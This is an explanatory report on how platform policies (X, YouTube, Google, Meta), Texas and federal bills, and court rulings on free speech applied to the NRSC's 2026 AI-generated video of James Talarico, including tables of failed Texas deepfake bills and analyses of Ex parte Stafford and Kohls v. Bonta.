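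Google's ad policy exempts inconsequential edits from declaration, but its examples are things like cropping, color correction and removing red eye. Its first example of content that does need a declaration is an ad in which a person appears to say something they never said. The exemption would still have been the committee's best argument, on the grounds that the ad claimed only that Talarico wrote these tweets, which is true with or without a synthetic face.

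### The video on YouTube

If the NRSC also uploaded the video to YouTube, which is likely but unconfirmed, it had to disclose the use of AI even if the video never ran as a paid ad. YouTube announced this requirement in March 2024 in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, and promised a more prominent label for videos about elections and other sensitive topics.

The NRSC's own label, in faint type inside the picture, would not have met YouTube's requirement, because uploaders had to use YouTube's setting for disclosing altered or synthetic content. YouTube sometimes selected the setting for people who mentioned synthetic content in a title or description, but the NRSC's label was in neither place. The NRSC's earlier deepfake of Chuck Schumer did carry a YouTube notice about altered or synthetic content, either because the committee had declared the AI or because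 YouTube had added the notice itself. Viewers of that video therefore got a second notice, in a standard format and outside the NRSC's control.

The NRSC would probably have faced very little penalty for a first failure to disclose the use of AI in the Talarico video. YouTube aimed its heavier penalties, including suspension from a program that shares ad revenue, at people who "consistently" failed to disclose. Disclosure also had little downside, because YouTube promised that disclosing would not limit a video's audience.

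Two months later, in May 2026, YouTube made its labels easier to see by putting them directly below the player on longer videos and on the picture itself in Shorts, its short-video format (YouTube, 2026). It also began to detect AI content automatically. The later version of its policy, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, explains that uploaders cannot remove a label based on C2PA metadata, a technical record of how a file was made. None of this was in place when the NRSC released the video, although a copy still online in May might have received the new label.

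### The video as a Google or Meta ad

Google was the first of these companies to announce a rule for AI in election ads. Its *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic content prominently from mid-November. At first, advertisers had to write the notice themselves. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) introduced the checkbox and had Google generate the notice in certain formats, including ads that play before or during YouTube videos.

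If the NRSC had run the video as one of those YouTube ads and ticked the box, Google would have added its own label, so the size of the NRSC's label would not have mattered. In other formats, Google required the advertiser's notice to be "clear and conspicuous" and in a place where users were likely to notice it. Google would probably have accepted the words "AI GENERATED", since its examples include "This video content was synthetically generated." The label's size and faintness would have been the problem, as they would have been under the rule Public Citizen requested from the FEC.

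Google's seven-day warning delays its penalty against an account, so a sponsor that breaks the rules in the last days of a campaign may no longer need the account when the penalty takes effect. The warning applies only to penalties against the account, so Google could still decline to run a particular ad.

Meta announced its ad rule in November 2023 and applied it from 2024, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In March 2026 the rule covered photorealistic video that someone had "digitally created or altered" to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Meta has since replaced that phrase with "created or edited using third-party generative AI tools." Texas legislators did the opposite in 2019, removing the reference to AI from their definition. The NRSC's video would fall under either version of Meta's rule, provided the committee did not make it with Meta's own tools.

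Since 1 June 2026, Meta has also automatically checked ads for AI content. When it finds any, it puts a notice in "About this ad," which users reach through a three-dot menu. Viewers who do not suspect a fake have little reason to open that menu, so the notice may be even easier to miss than the NRSC's small type.

Google and Meta would both have required a "Paid for by" notice on a paid version of the video, as federal law does. Meta also blocks new political ads in the final week of the campaign because, it says, opponents may not have time to contest new claims (Meta, 2026). Ads that have already run can continue, so a sponsor could avoid the block by starting a deepfake ad eight days before the election.

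TikTok announced a ban on paid political ads in 2019, but a ban of that kind does not affect a video that a committee posts for free.

### How Meta handles unpaid AI videos

Meta's rule for unpaid posts looks stricter than X's because it requires a declaration whether or not the post is deceptive. In Meta's own example, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market needs a label, even though it wouldn't mislead anyone about anything important. The NRSC would have had to use Meta's disclosure tool if it had posted the Talarico video on Facebook or Instagram.

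Meta used to remove some manipulated media. In July 2024, it moved its rule on such media from a list of misinformation it removes to a list of content it labels, according to a page from Loyola University Chicago. Meta had already begun labeling a wider range of AI posts, a change that its *Labeling AI Content* dates to May 2024.

In practice, whether a video gets labeled depends heavily on the person who posts it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its handling of posts, described an example in its 2026 decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. In June 2025, a Facebook page posted an AI video of wrecked buildings and presented it as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. The post had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until one of those users appealed and the board took the case.

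Meta's review board found that the company could automatically detect AI only in still images. A video got the ordinary label if the uploader declared the AI or, rarely, if someone referred the post to Meta's policy staff. Those staff could also apply a stronger "High Risk AI" label to content likely to deceive the public on an important matter, and the board ruled that the Haifa video should have had one. The board also asked Meta to explain the penalties for failing to declare AI, which suggests it thought the existing rule was unclear.

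The Talarico video is a weaker case for the stronger label than the Haifa post, which passed off invented destruction as news during a war. The NRSC put its logo on the video and disclosed that it used AI, though poorly. It had also announced this in a press release and would have gained little by hiding it from Meta. An ordinary "AI info" label is the most likely outcome, but only because this sponsor had reason to disclose the AI.

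### What labels change for viewers

These rules would have done little for voters if people ignore or disbelieve labels. During a presidential election campaign, researchers tested several kinds of warning on 925 X users who saw manipulated content about the candidates. Users judged the content significantly less accurate when a warning covered it. A combination of warnings that included a community note, a correction written by other users, had a similar effect. A second test with 649 X users after the election confirmed the results.

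The warnings did not significantly change participants' willingness to share the content. When participants explained their answers, they tended to trust the community notes more than the labels and covers, even when the labels and covers cited professional fact-checkers. A visible note from other users might therefore have helped viewers of the Talarico video more than a label from X itself.

Those results offer little support for the NRSC's label. A cover works partly because users have to deal with it before they can see the post, whereas the NRSC's label did not interrupt the video. A viewer has to notice a label before it can change what they believe. The experiment did not test small type like the NRSC's, so it cannot show how many people would have missed the label.

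Even a label that everyone noticed could have misled viewers. The participants were judging manipulated content, and the warnings rightly made them doubt it. But most of the words in the Talarico video were genuine. Some viewers who saw "AI GENERATED" in large letters might have concluded that he never wrote the tweets, while others might have accepted the tweets and assumed that the remarks between them were also his. A useful notice would have had to explain that the performance was synthetic, that the quotations came from old posts and that the NRSC had written the rest. Google's and YouTube's standard labels do not include that detail.

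### Contract terms, not law

A platform's rules bind users because users accept them when they open an account or buy an ad. If the NRSC broke X's policy, X could penalize the account, but the violation would not be an offense, so no prosecutor or agency could punish the committee for it. Talarico could report the post, but he had no practical way to make X act on the report, particularly since X reserves the right to take no action in doubtful cases.

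Neither the Federal Election Campaign Act nor Texas's criminal deepfake law requires a platform to have an AI policy. The companies adopted these election rules themselves and can change them, as Meta did when it rewrote its definition in the middle of the 2026 campaign. In response to laws that do require AI labels on ads, Google introduced a separate label setting. Its *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) cites regulations in the European Union, India and New York, and tells election advertisers to keep using the older checkbox.

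X also had little legal reason to remove the video. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content its users supply. If the video defamed Talarico, he could sue the NRSC for making it, but probably not X for hosting it. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable, so X would have run little legal risk by removing the video.

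Section 230 has exceptions, including one for federal criminal law, but none clearly fits an ordinary post of this video. It also overrides state laws that conflict with it, which makes it hard for a state to hold platforms liable for the deepfakes their users post. A federal court struck down a California law that required large platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes. Legislators could more easily regulate the people who make and pay for videos like the NRSC's than the platforms that host them.

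## Attempts to write new rules in Austin and Washington, 2023 to 2026

Texas legislators filed at least seven bills in 2023 and 2025 that would have tightened the state's criminal deepfake law or added a separate rule. Talarico wrote one of the bills. None became law. Three days before the 2026 election, KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) still described AI-generated political ads as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days before an election.

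The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so its 2025 session was the last regular one before the NRSC posted its video. All six 2025 bills would have taken effect that September, six months before the video appeared.

| Bill | Author | When it would have applied | Main change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 1044 (2023) | Nathan Johnson | 90 days before an election | Longer window; new crime for altered images | Senate passed it 31–0; died in a House committee |
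| House Bill 401 (2025) | Mary González | All year | Removes the window | Did not become law |
| House Bill 556 (2025) | Mary González | Within 30 days of an election | Adds images, audio and text | Did not become law |
| Senate Bill 228 (2025) | Royce West | All year | New crime for realistic AI fakes in political ads | Did not become law |
| House Bill 366 (2025) | Dade Phelan | All year | Requires disclosure of altered media in political ads | House passed it 102–40; died in the Senate |
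| House Bill 2795 (2025) | James Talarico | All year | Removes the window; new crime for altered images | Did not become law |
| Senate Bill 893 (2025) | Nathan Johnson and Lois Kolkhorst | All year | Same as House Bill 2795, later with audio, a satire exemption and injunctions | Senate passed it 30–0; died in a House committee |

### The 90-day window

Johnson's *S.B. No. 1044* would have set a window that opened 90 days "before the date of the election" and closed on election day. A prosecutor could argue that the existing phrase, "within 30 days of an election," also covers the month after one, and Johnson's wording would have ruled that out. The bill would also have covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake, so a committee that hired a contractor could not have defended itself by saying that somebody else made the video.

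In the statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 1044* (2023), Johnson explained that voters now had to be wary of doctored still images as well as videos, but gave no reason for tripling the window.

The NRSC posted its video 76 days before the Republican runoff, and the bill's window was 90 days. But the bill referred to "the election," which most naturally means the election the video's maker wanted to influence. For an attack on Talarico, that was the November election, and the window would have opened on 5 August. A prosecutor would have had to show that the NRSC was trying to affect a runoff in which Talarico was not a candidate, or persuade a judge that any upcoming election counted. The NRSC would probably have won that dispute under the rule of lenity.

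The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 April 2023. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, it went to the House Elections Committee eight days later and got no further.

### Talarico's bill and its Senate twin

González's *H.B. No. 401*, the simplest proposal in 2025, would only have deleted the words "within 30 days of an election." Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795* would have deleted them too, but it would also have rewritten the offense. Like Johnson's earlier bill, it would have covered people who have a deepfake made for them. It would also have moved the intent to deceive from the definition of a deepfake to the crime itself. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the accused meant to deceive people, whereas under the current definition, the video must have been "created with the intent to deceive."

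If House Bill 2795 had become law and applied to the Senate race, the NRSC could not have used the video's date as a defense. The case would have depended on whether the committee intended to deceive viewers.

The bill gave an affirmative defense to people who clearly labeled an altered still image, but not to people who labeled an altered video. A prosecutor could have argued that the legislature had considered labels and decided that they should not excuse a deepfake video. The NRSC could still have offered its faint label as evidence of its intent, as it could under the 2019 law.

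Johnson filed the same text in the Texas Senate as *S.B. No. 893*, and Lois Kolkhorst, a Republican, joined him as co-author. The *Senate Journal* (2025) records that on 24 March 2025 senators adopted Johnson's floor amendment and then passed the bill without opposition. The 30 senators who voted for it included Bryan Hughes, who wrote the 2019 law that created the crime and set the 30-day limit that the bill would remove.

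The amendment would have given the NRSC a better defense than Talarico's bill. *S.B. No. 893* (Johnson and Kolkhorst, 2025), the version the Senate passed, exempts any video that reasonable viewers would recognize as satire of the person shown. Talarico's bill exempted satirical images but not satirical videos. The comic touches in the NRSC's video make the mockery plain without revealing that the footage is synthetic, and the Senate exemption's wording does not clearly require viewers to know that.

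The amendment also covered deepfake audio and let the person depicted seek an injunction against further violations. Texas law already allows anyone harmed by a violation of the Election Code to seek an injunction, so the second change mainly clarified who could sue.

In *SB 893*, the advocacy group Texas Policy Research praised the aim of preventing deception but warned of overreach, and recommended a "no" vote unless the legislature amended the bill. The group wanted explicit protection for satire and editorial content and clear requirements for how a label should look. The Senate's amendment largely met the first request but not the second. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 893*, the House sent the bill to its Elections Committee on 9 April and took no recorded action after that.

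### Two broader bans

González's *H.B. No. 556* would have widened the kinds of media covered and kept the 30-day window. It would have replaced "deep fake video" with "artificially generated media," a term covering images, audio, video, radio broadcasts and written text. The material would no longer have had to show a real person doing something that never happened. Anything created or modified with generative AI "or other computer software" and intended to deceive would have qualified. Read literally, that includes a misleading campaign flyer typed in a word processor. The NRSC's video would have met this definition more easily than the current one, but the bill would not have covered a post made 46 days before the runoff window opened.

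West's *S.B. No. 228* proposed a separate crime for political advertising that contains a realistic but false AI depiction of a candidate. The bill had no pre-election window, made no exception for labeled ads, and would not have required prosecutors to prove an intent to deceive. On those points it was the strictest of the seven bills, although its penalty was lighter than the one for the existing deepfake crime.

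West's bill had a weakness that would have helped the NRSC. It covered a fake only if it gave a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding" of the candidate than the "unaltered, original version" of the recording would have. That test suits a doctored clip of a real recording, but the Talarico video was based on tweets and had no original recording. If a court had compared the video with the tweets, the committee could have argued that both gave the same impression of his views, and the prosecutor would have had to rely on the thirty added words and the cheerful delivery.

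### Phelan's disclosure bill

Dade Phelan, a Republican and former speaker of the Texas House, proposed disclosure instead of a ban. His *H.B. No. 366* would have required a notice on political advertising that includes an image, recording or video of a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct "that did not occur in reality." The notice would have had to say so, in a font, size and color set by the Texas Ethics Commission. Leaving it out would have been a Class A misdemeanor, the same level as the deepfake crime.

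Phelan's original bill applied to everyone. According to the Texas House State Affairs Committee's *Bill Analysis, C.S.H.B. 366*, the committee narrowed it to officeholders, candidates and political committees; people who spend more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period; and people paid to distribute political advertising. The committee also required that the person act knowingly and intend to influence an election, and it exempted internet platforms, broadcasters and billboard owners that carry other people's ads.

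Phelan's opponents flooded his district with false mailers and ads during his 2024 primary, according to The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025). Some of his voters became so suspicious that they refused to believe Donald Trump had endorsed Phelan's opponent, which was true. Phelan told the House that "voters need to know what is real and what is not," and he compared the new notice to the familiar line about who paid for an ad.

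Phelan's opponents were mostly hardline conservatives from his own party. Andy Hopper, a Republican, said it was not the government's job to act as "a nanny state police force." Shelley Luther asked whether a person could go to jail for a year over a cartoon. Phelan did not dispute the penalty and answered, "All you have to do is disclose it," according to Texas Scorecard's *2025 the year Texas lawmakers tried to criminalize political memes*. The bill's text supports Luther's concern, because it exempted only superficial edits, such as changes to brightness or color, and had no exception for satire.

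Mitch Little objected to the $100 threshold, and the bill's wording supports his objection. The threshold counts everything a person spends on political advertising in the period, so an activist who paid for yard signs could have needed a notice on a meme that cost nothing. Texas Policy Research's *HB 366* also cites the risk of selective prosecution. Texas Scorecard, a conservative outlet, saw confirmation in Hood County, where police later arrested a local activist, Kolton Krottinger, over a satirical post that appeared to impersonate another activist. The case quickly collapsed. The arrest is evidence that police can misjudge satire, but it is weak evidence about this bill because it was made under existing law.

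These objections are weak when applied to the NRSC, a national party committee with professional staff that was already putting a notice on its AI videos. Phelan's bill would also have removed the committee's main factual defense, because a prosecutor would not have had to prove intent to deceive. The "real words" argument would have failed too, since the test covers a candidate's appearance and conduct as well as his speech.

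The Election Code's definition of "political advertising" includes material that appears on a website, though the NRSC might have argued that a free post on X does not qualify. The Ethics Commission's general counsel, James Tinley, told a House committee that the bill could cover online content, particularly if it looked like campaign advertising. The words "AI GENERATED" in small, faint type do not tell viewers that the events never happened, and the commission would have been very unlikely to approve that format. The NRSC would probably have added the official notice and released the video anyway.

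The bill went to the Senate after the House vote on 30 April 2025, and its last recorded action in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* is "Received from the House." In 2025, therefore, the Senate passed a deepfake bill to extend the crime, the House passed one to require a notice, and neither chamber took up the other's bill.

Talarico supported Phelan's bill, and his opponents reminded voters of it during the Senate race. Chalfant (2026) criticized him in *James Talarico Once Backed a Bill*, published in August on the conservative site Townhall.

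### Why removing the window might not have been enough

All seven bills would have put their rules in chapter 255 of the Election Code. That chapter is part of title 15, which under section 251.006 does not apply to candidates for federal office. None of the bills expressly extended its rules to federal races.

Whether House Bills 366 and 2795 would have covered the video depends on the disputed reading of section 251.006. If the section exempts only the candidates themselves, both bills could have applied to the NRSC in March 2026, but Paxton's and Cornyn's campaigns could have made unlabeled deepfakes of Talarico without breaking either. If the section excludes federal races from title 15, neither bill would have covered the video. Talarico's own bill would then have protected him as a state representative but not as a candidate for the US Senate.

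The exclusion might have weakened Phelan's bill more. The Ethics Commission would have written the rules for the notice, probably on the assumption that title 15 is a law about state and local offices, as the commission has long described it. Federal law was also more likely to preempt a required notice than the deepfake crime. New Hampshire's disclosure rule for push polls had already been held preempted in a congressional race, and Phelan's notice would also have compelled a statement in a federal campaign message.

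A future legislature could solve the first problem by stating that the deepfake rules apply to federal elections. It would still have to deal with preemption and the First Amendment.

### The 2027 session

Texas legislators could start filing bills for the next session on 9 November 2026, six days after Talarico won. They filed more than 1,200 that day, according to *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026). It is unclear whether any of these bills would change the criminal deepfake law, and filing continues into March.

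Two of the people who tried hardest to change the rules are leaving the legislature. Talarico is going to Washington, and Johnson will be attorney general. Democrats will take control of the House, and Republicans will keep the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*). That may help a bill like Senate Bill 893. Republican senators twice supported essentially the same proposal, which died in a House committee both times. A disclosure bill has no comparable record of support in the Senate.

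### The main bills in Congress

A federal law would avoid the problem of preemption. The Congressional Research Service lists twelve bills from 2023 and 2024 that would have banned deepfakes in federal campaigns or required disclaimers or reports on them. In the previous Congress, the House had passed two broad election bills with provisions on deepfakes, but neither became law.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act with two colleagues in September 2023. The bill would ban people, political committees and other entities from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. It exempts satire and parody, and also news coverage that discloses doubts about the material's authenticity. A candidate could sue for an injunction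 or damages.

Of the main federal proposals, this one fits the NRSC's video best. It expressly covers political committees, so nobody would have to show that the NRSC was acting for a candidate. It applies to both paid and unpaid distribution and isn't limited to a set period before an election. Talarico could also have sued under it without waiting for the FEC.

A label would not automatically have protected the committee. The bill's test is what a reasonable person would believe after considering the material and how it reached them. A notice that viewers could easily read might defeat a claim, but one that a forensics expert overlooked would be less likely to. The NRSC would have had a better chance with the parody exemption, for the same reasons as under the Texas Senate's bill.

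Klobuchar introduced her second, milder bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, in March 2024 with Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska. It would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act to require a disclaimer on political ads with images, audio or video substantially generated by AI, with an exception for minor edits such as cropping and color correction. A party committee's paid ad with a synthetic Talarico would clearly need the disclaimer, and the dispute would be about whether small, faint type was adequate.

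The unpaid post on X fits less easily into that scheme, because the campaign act mostly regulates online material that someone has paid to place. The FEC would also enforce this law, and in March 2026 it could not have acted on a complaint under it, just as it could not act on other complaints.

The Senate Rules Committee approved an amended version of the disclaimer bill in May 2024, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced the ban in March 2025. In June 2026, three months after the NRSC's video, Axios reported that Democrats wanted to make campaigns disclose their use of AI if they retook Congress. Democrats will have a Senate majority in January, but bills from the current Congress expire when it ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. A new law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

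The Congressional Research Service warned that if Congress told the FEC to regulate AI ads without saying how, the commissioners might not find four votes for any rule. The long argument over Public Citizen's petition makes that a realistic concern. A statute that defines the prohibited content and lets candidates sue, as the Klobuchar–Hawley bill does, would depend much less on the commission.

In May 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants unanimously condemned deceptive generative AI in campaigns as a breach of the association's code of ethics. That standard is voluntary, and it did not stop the NRSC from treating AI-generated depictions of opponents as a routine kind of ad.

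### The Federal Communications Commission's proposal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, tried to require disclosure without a new statute. On 25 July 2024 it proposed that stations and certain other licensees announce on air when a political ad contains "AI-generated content." They would also have had to note this in their political files, their public records of the political ads they sell.

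Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's Republican chairman, had written to the FCC the month before to object that the rules would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction and could cause confusion just before an election. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, wrote three days later in support and said the FCC could contribute its expertise in telecommunications. Cooksey was also arguing at the time that the FEC had no power to write a rule on AI ads, so under his position neither agency could have required a notice.

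If the NRSC had bought television time, the proposal would have required the station to make the announcement, so viewers would not have had to depend on small type that the committee had designed. But the FCC's authority over political advertising comes from its regulation of broadcasting, cable and satellite services. It does not license X or YouTube, so a rule for stations could not have applied to a video that the NRSC posted online.

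The FCC had not adopted the rule when the video appeared. Brendan Carr, a Republican who had voted against the proposal, became the commission's chairman in January 2025, which made adoption unlikely.

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on robocalls, so callers need people's prior consent to use them. The NRSC broke no FCC rule by posting its video of Talarico on X, but using the same synthetic voice in an automated call to Texans who had not agreed to receive it would have been illegal, regardless of any label.

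### Other states and the threat of a federal override

By the end of 2025, about 28 states, including Texas, had laws on deepfakes in elections, and the total may have risen during the 2026 legislative sessions. Most of these laws require a label on deceptive synthetic media instead of banning it, and many apply only during a set period before an election. Michigan, for example, restricts such media in the 90 days before an election unless it carries a disclaimer.

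Florida requires certain political ads made with generative AI to carry a prescribed statement. In a video, the statement must be readable throughout and fill at least 4 percent of the picture's height. The label on the NRSC's video faded for more than a minute, so it would probably have failed that test. Minnesota goes further and makes it a crime to spread certain election deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, even if they are labeled. In a US Senate race, all of these laws face the same federal preemption argument as the Texas criminal statute.

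A broader federal policy on AI could also override state rules on political deepfakes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill did not specifically exempt election laws, but it exempted laws to the extent that they carried criminal penalties. The Texas deepfake crime would have survived, as would the notice requirement in Phelan's bill, but labeling rules that other states enforce through civil lawsuits or fines would have been more vulnerable. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision that July.

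Trump returned to the idea in a December 2025 executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he called for federal legislation to replace them. The order listed some subjects that the legislation should leave to the states, such as child safety, but did not list election deepfakes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Texas criminal law was still in force when the NRSC posted its video.

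The 2019 Texas law also has some protection against an override aimed specifically at AI. Its definition of a deepfake does not mention AI, so Texas could argue that the law regulates election deception rather than AI. West's bill, which covered only generative AI, would have been much easier to challenge.

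## What the courts allow: deepfake laws, free speech and defamation

Even a Texas deepfake law that applied all year and clearly covered Senate races would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Between 2024 and 2026, federal judges ruled against such laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota's ban stayed in force only because its challengers ran into procedural problems. Talarico could also have sued for defamation without an election statute or a willing prosecutor, but his case would have been weak.

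### False statements in politics

The First Amendment gives its strongest protection to speech about candidates and public affairs. Voters need that speech to choose their officials, and officials who could punish it would have reason to target their critics. The protection covers even unfair attacks, and it applies to party committees as well as private citizens.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, to a law that restricts speech because of its topic or message. The government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no measure that restricts speech less would serve it.

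The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water district board in California, told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal, and the Supreme Court struck the act down 6–3.

The six justices split over their reasoning. Four refused to treat false statements as an unprotected category of speech, and pointed out that the government could expose impostors by publishing a database of real medal winners. Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a more lenient test and thought a narrower law might be constitutional. Both opinions left room for laws against fraud, perjury and defamation, which punish lies that do a particular kind of harm. Breyer added that political lies may do more damage than others,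 but that the risk of selective prosecution is also high.

After *Alvarez*, a state cannot punish the NRSC merely because Talarico never gave the performance in the video. The state must also identify a harm. Fraud victims lose money and defamation victims suffer damage to their reputations, but it is much less clear that the law recognizes a comparable harm to a voter who believes a fake video.

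### Ex parte Stafford

In 2024 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals applied these principles to section 255.004(b) of the Election Code, which is in the same section as the deepfake crime. Subsection (b) forbade anyone to knowingly represent that a campaign communication came from "a source other than its true source," with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist, had sent text messages during a local race that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign, according to the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex Parte* (2023). After he was indicted, he asked the trial court in Collin County to dismiss the charge as unconstitutional, and it refused.

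The Texas Court of Appeals in Dallas sided with Stafford in *Ex parte Stafford* on 1 May 2023. It accepted that Texas has an interest in honest elections but thought the subsection reached far beyond dishonest messages. On its reading, a volunteer who texted voters from an anonymized number could face charges, and so could Hamilton, Madison and Jay for publishing the Federalist Papers under a pseudonym. The court also doubted that Texas needed the subsection, since section 255.005 already prohibited people from misrepresenting their identity.

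Prosecutors replied that the court had misread the law, because the subsection punished people for giving a false source and an anonymous message gives no source. That is a sensible reading of the words, but the Court of Criminal Appeals rejected it on 4 September 2024. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) summarizes the opinions. Judge Jesse McClure, writing for six of the nine judges, agreed that preventing dishonest conduct in elections is a compelling interest but found the subsection too broad to serve it.

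McClure first objected to the intent requirement. Nearly everyone who speaks about an election hopes to influence it, so he found it "difficult to imagine what speech would not be included." The law also applied to messages that merely related to a campaign, and it did not define "true source." Citizens would have to depend on the "sense of humor, kindness, or leniency of prosecutors." In a concurrence that three colleagues joined, Judge Sharon Keller worried about parody accounts and satirical publications such as *The Onion*.

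The only dissenter, Judge Kevin Yeary, accused the majority of reading the law to "ensure its unconstitutionality." He would have limited it to messages that falsely name a real person or organization as their source. He saw such false naming as a kind of fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. He also pointed out that Stafford could have sent the same political message under his own name.

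The *Stafford* court did not decide whether the deepfake subsection, 255.004(d), is constitutional, and there is no known ruling on that question. That subsection differs from the one the court reviewed in ways that matter to the court's reasoning.

| | Subsection (b), which the court rejected | Subsection (d), the deepfake crime |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | To injure a candidate or influence an election | The same |
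| Material covered | Any "campaign communication" | Video only |
| What must be false | The stated source, though the court thought the wording also caught anonymous and truthful messages | The event shown, though the words spoken in the video may be true |
| Deception | The sender knowingly represents a source other than the true one | The video's creator intends to deceive |
| Timing | All year | Within 30 days of an election |

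The requirement of an intent to deceive addresses many of the judges' concerns, because it would exclude pseudonymous essays and most parody. The time limit also helps justify the law. Texas argued in *Stafford* that a reply cannot undo the damage once a false message is out, and the court conceded that this may sometimes be true. That argument is strongest for a fake that appears days before the vote. It does not support restricting one that appears after an election, which is another reason to doubt the reading of "within 30 days of an election" that would have covered the NRSC's March post.

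The subsection still has the intent requirement that McClure criticized first. A prosecutor also doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the video or changed a vote, so a defendant could argue that Texas is punishing a lie even if it harmed no one. Texas could have required a label instead, as the House voted to do in 2025, and under strict scrutiny that milder option is a serious problem for the law.

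Courts distrust speech laws that treat speakers differently. The disputed narrow reading of section 251.006, under which the deepfake crime covers the NRSC but not rival federal candidates, could therefore make the law harder to defend. The legislature drafted the deepfake subsection more carefully than the neighboring one, but after *Stafford* a Texas court could well strike it down too.

### California: a ban with a label for satire

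In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan," published a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris, then the vice president, in which a synthetic Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labeled the video a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and on 17 September signed two deepfake bills. Kohls's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued within minutes.

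Assembly Bill 2839 banned realistic digital fakes of a candidate's words or actions if the fakes were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the ban covered the 120 days before an election. It also applied to some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Satirists could publish fakes if they added a prescribed label, as could candidates who made fakes of themselves. Anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue.

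Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told The Washington Times (2024) that the judge seemed "very skeptical" of restrictions on false campaign statements, even when the speaker knows they are false. Mendez made the injunction permanent on 29 August 2025, but only for the people and organizations that had sued. He explained his reasons in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

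Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest. He cited evidence that deepfakes can mislead voters or persuade them to stay home, including the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed candidates but not flattering ones. It also gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than ordinary speakers. California argued that it was only regulating fraud and defamation. He replied that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and be harmed by it, and that defamation law lets only the injured person sue. In his view, an intent to "deceive and manipulate" was not enough under *Alvarez*. That reads *Alvarez* somewhat more broadly than the six justices in the majority did, since two of them expected narrower laws to survive.

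California also had milder options. Mendez suggested a law limited to false information about when and how to vote, or to fakes that actually intimidate or obstruct voters. The state could also have let only injured candidates sue, or relied on fact-checking and crowdsourced corrections such as X's Community Notes.

He also found the law too vague, because the same video may repel one voter and please another. The state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke the law. The Texas crime avoids part of this problem because it depends on what the video's maker intended rather than on the video's predicted effect. It also covers flattering deepfakes, because a person can intend to influence an election by making a candidate look good.

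Mendez ruled against the California law despite its labeling rule for satire. At the required size, the label would have filled the screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." When California offered to drop the size rule, he answered that labeling only satire and candidates' fakes of themselves would leave more harmful deceptions unlabeled.

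Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez had also ruled against Assembly Bill 2655, which required large platforms to remove users' deepfakes close to an election. He held that the law conflicted with Section 230. California appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answering brief on 11 March 2026, the day the NRSC posted its video. Two free-speech groups supported them a week later in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). No decision from the Ninth Circuit was known by early December. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's account of the answering brief deals only with the platform law, so the state may not be contesting the ruling on Assembly Bill 2839.

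### Minnesota: a ban that no court has upheld

Minnesota's ban is harsher than California's because even a labeled deepfake can be a crime if the person who shares it knows it is fake and means to hurt a candidate or influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* describes the ban as covering the 90 days before an election or nominating convention. FindLaw instead describes the pre-election period as the time when people are voting.

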